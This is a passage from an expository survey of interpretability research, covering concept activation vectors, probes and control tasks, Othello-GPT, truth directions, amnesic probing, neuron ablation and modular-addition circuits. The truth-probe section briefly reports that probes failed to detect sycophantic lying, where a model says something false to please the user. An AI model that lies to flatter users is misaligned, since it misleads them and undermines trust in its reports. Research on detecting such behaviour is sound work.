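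Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but it changes considerably when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations. Final-layer neurons may also differ from the hidden units that researchers most want to understand. Even a sound score is an estimate from a sample. In simulations, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Benchmarks that combine several scores for SAEs have their own reliability problems.

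All 18 scores concern which inputs make a unit fire. Oikarinen and colleagues consider it equally important to explain what the unit does to the output, but they do not test this.

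## Looking for human concepts in trained networks

Most searches for hand-chosen concepts rely on a correlation between people's labels and a network's activations. A strong correlation doesn't show that the network uses the concept. It can also be weaker evidence than it seems that the concept is present, because it depends partly on the examples and the probe.

### One network, two sets of labelled images

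In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one network twice, using a different set of labelled images each time. The network was a ResNet18, a common type of image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The two sets were parts of the Broden collection, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Since the network and the methods stayed the same, any difference between the explanations had to come from the images and their labels.

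The simplest method fitted a weighted sum that predicts the network's answer from the objects people had marked in each image. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

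Network Dissection's labels also changed with the dataset. Of 123 neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with each dataset, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. A neuron's score for the other dataset's concept was usually below 0.04, the method's threshold for a detector, so polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, do not seem to explain most of the differences.

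They also trained CAVs for 32 concepts, each present in more than 1% of the images. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. (AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.) But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". One likely reason is that a classifier's weights must also cancel out whatever else varies in its training images. Two vectors can therefore both detect ceilings but point in quite different directions, so it is hard to call either the network's own direction for "ceiling".

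Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. They tested each method on only one network, because few datasets have suitable labels.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network first recognises toilets and showers, so those concepts should be easier to learn than the class. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept and class on features from a ResNet18. They measured average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above the others, and adjusted it so that rare and common concepts were comparable. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird photographs often used with concept bottleneck models, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

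The explanations might still rely mostly on a few easily learned concepts, which these medians would not show. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore examined the five most important concepts for each of ten random scenes, according to IBD, a method that splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder. For every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

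This is evidence, but not proof, against the idea that the network recognises a scene by combining these named objects. Each concept classifier was linear and used only one set of features, whereas the whole network had been trained to recognise scenes. An earlier layer might detect stoves and contribute to "kitchen" even if those features retain little information about stoves. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

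People also have to recognise the concepts in an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth saw ten example images for each class. Each participant worked through ten images. Those in the concept groups marked which concepts were present, and the interface used their answers to score four possible scenes. One of the four was the model's prediction, so a random guess would pick it 25% of the time.

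| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median seconds per image | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 | 63.6% |
| Example images | not measured | 11.6 | 60.0% |

In the last column, the prediction for the concept groups is the scene with the highest score. The advantage over example images is small compared with the standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

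The paper's upper limit of 32 concepts comes mostly from a second task. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model's answers, then chose the one they preferred. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The limit therefore reflects how many concepts most participants wanted to read. No group made predictions with more than 32 concepts, and predictions were about as accurate with 32 as with 8. Developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations than these participants, who had little background in machine learning. Even so, the bird bottleneck draws on 112 concepts and Network Dissection on 1,197, far more than most participants wanted.

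### What else a concept vector picks up

A CAV is named after its example set, but it may represent more than that name suggests. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Explaining Explainability* using an artificial dataset called Elements. Each image contains several simple objects. The researchers control each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position, and they also define the classes. If a class is "striped triangles", an accurate network must use stripes and triangles, so the researchers can compare an explanation with a known answer.

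Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second, every red object was a triangle, but triangles could have other colours. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The "red" and "triangle" CAVs became more alike from one version to the next, an effect the researchers call entanglement, and in the third they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

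Entanglement can produce a misleading explanation. In the second version, "red" had a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", although that class isn't defined by colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it probably didn't rely on red. But a network could still give redness a little weight without making any mistakes, because every red object in this dataset is a triangle.

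CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts tended to point away from each other. The "red" vector therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green".

Correlated concepts can mislead networks trained directly on concept labels too. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, erased the bill from a bird photograph, and their network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. They also trained networks on generated images in which a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) always appeared together. On test images where the shapes appeared independently, the networks detected the torus with 99.5% accuracy but the icosphere with 43.1%, because they had learned to detect the torus and used it as a proxy for the icosphere.

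Sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV can reveal some of these extra meanings. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes this way, using a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example photographs contained suits and ties.

The choice of layer can also change the conclusion. In one Elements network, a CAV for "cross" appeared to count in favour of "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, even though shape CAVs were over 93% accurate at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" appeared to favour "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but not at earlier ones, although the "striped" CAVs were more than 96% accurate at all the layers tested.

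Nicolson and colleagues give a mathematical reason for such differences. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns activations $a$ at one layer into activations at a later layer. Two concept vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same effect only if, for every input,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

Suppose $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $v_1$ adds 1 to a neuron. Adding $v_1$ changes the output from 2 to 3 for an image that gives the neuron a value of 2, but leaves it at 0 for an image that gives it −2. The later vector would have to add 1 for the first image and nothing for the second, which a fixed vector can't do. Nicolson and colleagues also used gradient descent to search for the best-matching later vector and still found a mismatch, though real CAVs matched across layers better than random ones. They suggest that CAVs from different layers represent different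 components of a concept.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in its examples, because a convolutional network has separate activations for each region of the image and the CAV has a weight for each activation. Examples with stripes only on the left produced a CAV with large weights on the left and nearly none on the right. This can be useful when position matters. For a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", CAVs made from left-hand examples had high TCAV scores, while those from right-hand examples often scored no better than chance. In skin-cancer images, a CAV for "dark corners" should depend on position, but one for "ruler" should not.

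Nicolson and colleagues advise analysts to make CAVs at several layers, compare related CAVs with one another, and map each CAV's weights across the image.

### TCAV's test against random examples

To guard against unreliable results, TCAV retrains each CAV with fresh random pictures and removes concepts whose influence isn't consistently positive or negative. The scores can still vary a great deal between runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that different random samples give different scores for the same model and concept. Using more random examples makes the CAV steadier, but *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that the TCAV score doesn't necessarily become steadier at the same rate.

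The toy bird classifier shows how this can happen. With the CAV (0.8, 0, −0.6) and the gradient (0.6, 1, 0.8), the effect of "yellow belly" on the goldfinch score is exactly 0. If a new random sample shifts the CAV to (0.81, 0, −0.59), the effect becomes 0.014, and if another shifts it to (0.79, 0, −0.61), the effect becomes −0.014. If every goldfinch photograph has this gradient, the small change from the first shifted CAV to the second drops the TCAV score from 1 to 0, because the score depends only on the sign of each photograph's effect.

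The comparison with random vectors guards against meaningless vectors, but an entangled vector has a real meaning that its name only partly describes. The "red" CAV in Elements differs from a random direction because it also represents triangles, so passing the test wouldn't show that the network responds to redness.

### Control tasks for probes

The corresponding check for probes uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" had the same arbitrary tag in every sentence. Because these tags have no grammatical meaning, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising its tag.

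| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones. It could therefore have reached much of its 97.3% by memorising each word's usual tag, such as noun for "dog", even if ELMo had not grouped nouns together. A high score on random labels doesn't show that the real concept is absent, but Barez and colleagues note that low selectivity leaves researchers unable to tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so using a simple probe does not rule the problem out. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity, but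 shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict their parts of speech.

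Their results also indicate a weakness of the method. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags using first-layer activations and 65.2% using second-layer activations, so the control score depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same dependence, with control accuracy falling substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike natural language, since a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it for every word seen in training.

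Part of the original result also holds in more recent models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied control tasks to 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and to six languages. In English, probes for inflection (such as past tense or plural) were about 90% to 100% accurate at every layer, with a selectivity of 40 to 60 percentage points. The probes therefore did not detect past tense just by memorising words.

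Probes for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute most of this accuracy to surface correlations. However, near-zero selectivity is hard to interpret here because predicting the base form and predicting a random label both require identifying the word. Activations that encoded word identity perfectly could produce high scores on both tasks and almost no difference between them.

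### From "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours"

A probe can also do badly because researchers chose a concept slightly different from the one in the network. The best-known example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip the opponent's discs trapped between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

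Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, slightly better than the roughly 27% they reached on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

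Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They called each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A disc that stays black therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" at every turn. With these labels, linear probes worked better than the earlier nonlinear ones:

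| Probe and labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0% | 37.0% |

Always guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

A little arithmetic explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then the disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

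$$\text{colour} = m \times t$$

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product in all four cases. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. Its high accuracy was evidence that the activations contained the colours, but the probe itself did part of the computation. The linear probe's poor result made a simple representation look complicated.

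The second description is useful to the network because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that attend only to one player's moves, and adding the new directions to the activations changed which moves the network predicted.

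Later studies support and refine this reading. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a probe for each square reached 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new one, accuracy fell to 33%, the same as guessing among three options. The network therefore appears to hold no second linear copy of the board at that layer. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds that separate probes for each square miss some of the structure, because the network's directions combine shared representations of squares and colours.

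### Probes for truth in language models

Researchers have found a similar near miss in language models. Many studies report a "truth direction" that separates activations of true and false statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of several models on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. When tested on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning they ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time.

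A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the city and the country belong together. The truth of the sentence is that match multiplied by 1 for an ordinary sentence and by −1 for a negated one, the same kind of product as in Othello. By the middle layers, the original probes also worked well on negated sentences, so the network apparently computes something closer to truth as processing continues. Someone who studied only positive sentences at an early layer would have found a probe with near-perfect accuracy and mislabeled it a truth probe.

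Poulis and colleagues also found that truth became readable later for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that probes generalised much less well when a statement took several steps to check. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, found that truth probes generalised well overall and that more capable models represented truth more consistently when sentences were negated. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to please the user. Training on all the types together produced a direction that worked for all of them. "Truth" may therefore be a good name for some directions, but success on one type of statement isn't enough to justify the name.

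### Information the network doesn't need

An accurate, correctly named probe can still detect a property that doesn't help the network do its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the networks on 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large set with mixed tenses.

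Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences from networks trained only on past-tense sentences and from networks trained on mixed tenses. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% with past-tense training and 82.9% with mixed training, where guessing gives 50%. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so memorising which verbs were past tense wouldn't have helped. Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

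Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started the word vectors at random instead, tense accuracy for that type of network, trained on the full range of sentences, fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In a separate artificial task, networks encoded a property well above chance even though it was random noise with respect to the answer, so a network can evidently encode information it doesn't need.

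Current language models can also fail to use information that would help them. For one task, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only the trials where the model gave the wrong answer. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer in 73.9% of them, 37 times the chance rate.

Nor does probe accuracy measure how much a concept shapes the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, could identify the speaker from the activations of wav2vec2, a speech model, with 94.5% accuracy, and the speech sound with 70.3%. They argue that these scores don't show which property matters more, because the two tasks are not on a common scale. They therefore reversed the direction of the probe. Their "encoding probe" predicts the activations from a list of properties, and they measure how much the error $E$ grows when they leave one property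 out:

$$\text{contribution of property } i = E(\text{all properties except } i) - E(\text{all properties})$$

This method also helps separate correlated concepts. If a probe detects nouns only because it recognises particular words, leaving out grammatical labels should not increase the error as long as word identity remains on the list. Shen and colleagues found that grammatical and word-level properties each contributed independently, so the models' grammatical information was not merely a by-product of recognising words. They note that the encoding probe is observational and cannot establish what role a property plays in the model's computations.

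## Removing or altering concepts to see whether the network uses them

A unit can respond to a concept without affecting the network's answer. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it must take away or change the concept's role in the prediction. Probes and Network Dissection test only the first condition. Testing the second requires intervening on the network, which can mislead if other units carry the same information or if the intervention damages something unrelated.

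### Removing the most selective neurons

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Ari Morcos and colleagues asked whether the neurons that look most meaningful are the ones a network depends on. They set one neuron's output to zero for every image, measured how much the network's error rose, and compared the rise with the neuron's class selectivity, which is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class. They tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet.

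A neuron's selectivity poorly predicted its importance, meaning how much removing it affected the network. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and removing many highly selective neurons made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information, which can also be high for neurons that carry information about several classes, predicted importance no better.

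The effect of removing a neuron depends partly on what replaces its output. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation harmed performance more than setting them to zero, and they used zero throughout.

They also point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features. In a ten-class dataset, a wheel detector that responded equally to cars, trucks and aeroplanes, and only to those, would have a class selectivity of 0.64, well below that of a neuron that responded only to trucks. The experiment therefore counts against "truck neurons" but doesn't show whether detectors for concepts such as wheels matter.

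Overall accuracy can also hide a neuron's effect. *Selectivity considered harmful*, by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, describes a study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues in which removing class-selective neurons made a network worse at particular classes, but accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a neuron after training shows only how a network copes without something it learned to rely on. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the quantity that training minimises:

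$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. The new term contains $\mu_{SI}$, the class selectivity of the neurons averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. With $\alpha = -1$, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. The average excludes the output layer, which has to be selective because each of its neurons stands for a class.

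They trained three image classifiers this way, 20 times at each setting. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | no change |
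| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | about 1% lower |

Increasing selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested, and to about 25% by $\alpha = 5$. Neurons that had stopped responding to most images did not explain the loss.

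A network could satisfy the new term by moving its selectivity from single neurons to weighted combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. That maximum also fell as they suppressed single-neuron selectivity more strongly, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. Most layers had therefore lost selectivity rather than moved it to combinations of neurons, and the network still classified images about as well.

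*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, a later study by Omkar Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, found that selectivity does matter early in training. They followed a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, each a full pass through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then dropped over the next few in the early and intermediate layers. Removing selective neurons from those layers also did more damage in the first epochs than later, though removing random neurons did even more damage throughout training.

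They then suppressed selectivity in the early and intermediate layers with $\alpha = -20$, far stronger than the settings that had helped ResNet18. Suppression from the start made the network much less accurate throughout training. When suppression began after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one. A network suppressed for only the first few epochs took more than 20 further epochs to recover. Encouraging selectivity early on did not help either.

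These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the strength and timing of the suppression differ. With $\alpha = -1$, Ranadive and colleagues saw little effect even when they suppressed selectivity from the start of training. The harm appeared at −5 and grew at −10 and −20. Leavitt and Morcos had improved ResNet18 with values between −0.1 and −2.5. A network can apparently manage with less selectivity than it would naturally learn, and with very little after the first epoch, but it learns badly if it has almost none at the start. The task may matter too, since ResNet20 had ten classes to distinguish instead of ImageNet's thousand, and it lost only about 2% with hardly any selectivity.

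Ranadive and colleagues speculate that class selectivity early in training is a crude shortcut. Early and late layers have similar activations at the start of training, so late layers could pass along whatever class information the early layers have extracted. They don't know why the shortcut helps later learning. If they are right, many of the class-selective neurons in a trained network's early and intermediate layers are left over from early training. But in the last group of layers, selective neurons stayed important throughout training.

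### Erasing grammar from a language model

Ablating a neuron removes everything that neuron represents, which may be several concepts or only part of one. To remove a single concept, researchers first have to locate it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. They then deleted the directions the probe had used and checked whether BERT could still predict words.

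For a direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

where $h$ is the original activation. In the toy bird classifier, the yellow-bellied bird has the activation (2, 1, 0) and scores 1.6 on the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6). Deleting that direction gives (0.72, 1, 0.96), which scores 0. The grey-bellied bird's activation changes from (0, 1, 2) to (0.96, 1, 1.28), which also scores 0. But the two activations still differ, and a new probe could separate them with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), on which they score 1.2 and 1.6.

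Elazar and colleagues therefore train a new probe and delete its directions repeatedly, until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, can easily delete too much. In the toy example, suppose the goldfinch score is a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 1, 0.8). The first deletion leaves the yellow-bellied bird's score at 2.2, and the second cuts it to 1. If the second direction also measures the brightness of the photograph, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the network relies on belly colour.

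The researchers used two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions to see how much damage any deletion of that size would do. In the second, they gave BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained the final step to see whether the missing property accounted for the damage.

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This accuracy is high because the input in this version of the experiment included the word to be predicted.

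| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
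| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing achieves, but deleting this information from BERT slightly improved its predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a property can be easy to read from a layer without contributing to the model's predictions.

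For this result, Elazar and colleagues deleted these directions only from BERT's last layer, and they suggest an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and the middle layers were the most sensitive.

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT mainly hurt its predictions of grammatical words. When the word to be predicted was hidden, deleting information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT then predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a".

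Ravichander and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by changing the training data instead of the activations. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences and others on the same number of mixed-tense examples. Probes could still read tense from the past-tense networks, which were at least as accurate as the mixed-tense networks on past-tense test sentences (65.1% against 63.5% for one type of network). This supports the claim that the networks didn't need tense for the task.

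### The damage done by deletion

Deleting 738 directions associated with grammatical relations reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words to 7%, but deleting as many random directions reduced it to 12%. Both deletions removed most of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, so the fall to 7% is weak evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, calculated by subtracting the average activation of all other words from the average activation of words with that label. It deletes 12 directions for 12 parts of speech, whereas the original procedure deleted 264. LEACE also deletes few directions, and its inventors proved that it removes all linear information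 about the concept. The figures in brackets in the table are for deleting the same number of random directions.

| Word accuracy after deleting | Iterative procedure | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

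With the iterative procedure, random deletion did more damage than deleting the property in two of the three cases, partly because this replication needed even more deletions than the original. With the newer methods, deleting the property always did more harm than random deletion, which supports the claim that BERT uses all three properties. But the iterative procedure greatly exaggerated the effect. Deleting grammatical relations lowers BERT's performance by about 7 to 15 percentage points with the newer methods, compared with 85 or more with the iterative procedure.

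Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries and named entities. The more precise deletion methods still remove only what a linear probe can read, so a network may recover the property in other ways. They also still remove anything strongly correlated with the property.

### A network that adds by rotation

Each of these tests starts from a concept that researchers already suspect the network uses. If the network solves its task in another way, they may test the wrong concept. Addition is a clear example, because at least one network adds numbers differently from the way people do.

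Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The textbook method is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Training used 30% of the possible pairs. The network memorised these first, but after about 10,000 epochs it also became almost perfect on the other 70%.

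The network treats each number as an angle. For a few whole numbers $k$, it represents $a$ by the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does the same for $b$. It then combines them with identities from school trigonometry. With $A$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $B$ for the angle $w_k b$, these are

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

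Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. The network needs no step for subtracting 113, because going round the circle takes care of it.

The main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not separate the answers clearly. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, while the correct answer gets 1. At the other four frequencies, the same wrong answer gets −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five have equal weight, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the correct answer scores 5.

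Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights, then tested whether they were enough to account for its scores. The formula with five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's output reduced the error on test pairs. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

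This method has no step for the concept "the sum has passed 113", which a researcher might have looked for. But it uses sines and cosines, which are familiar human concepts, so people could understand the method once someone had found it. The case is strong partly because it is small, with only 12,769 possible pairs, and researchers could inspect all the weights.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for this task. But the trigonometric mechanism also appears in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that takes pictures of numbers and produces a picture of their sum.

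### When almost any algorithm fits

Most neural networks are too large to analyze completely, so researchers often propose an algorithm and test whether the network behaves as if it were running that algorithm. This approach is called causal abstraction.

Suppose a language model reads "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Ana". One possible algorithm has an intermediate variable that records which of the two names comes second time round, the first or the second. The researcher looks for a part of the activation that holds this variable, by training a reversible function $\phi$, the alignment map, to rearrange the activation into separate blocks. The test then has four steps:

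1. Run the model on two sentences and apply $\phi$ to both activations.
2. Replace the variable's block in the first sentence with the block from the second.
3. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation, and let the model finish.
4. Check whether it gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. A high value looks like strong evidence that the network uses the supposed variable, because changing that variable changed the output as predicted.

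Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this evidence is worthless if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
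- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task has an alignment map that passes the test perfectly on all swaps between possible inputs. The second and third assumptions help explain why. Each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's answer after a swap. Some activation always produces this answer, so the map can send the result to that activation. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

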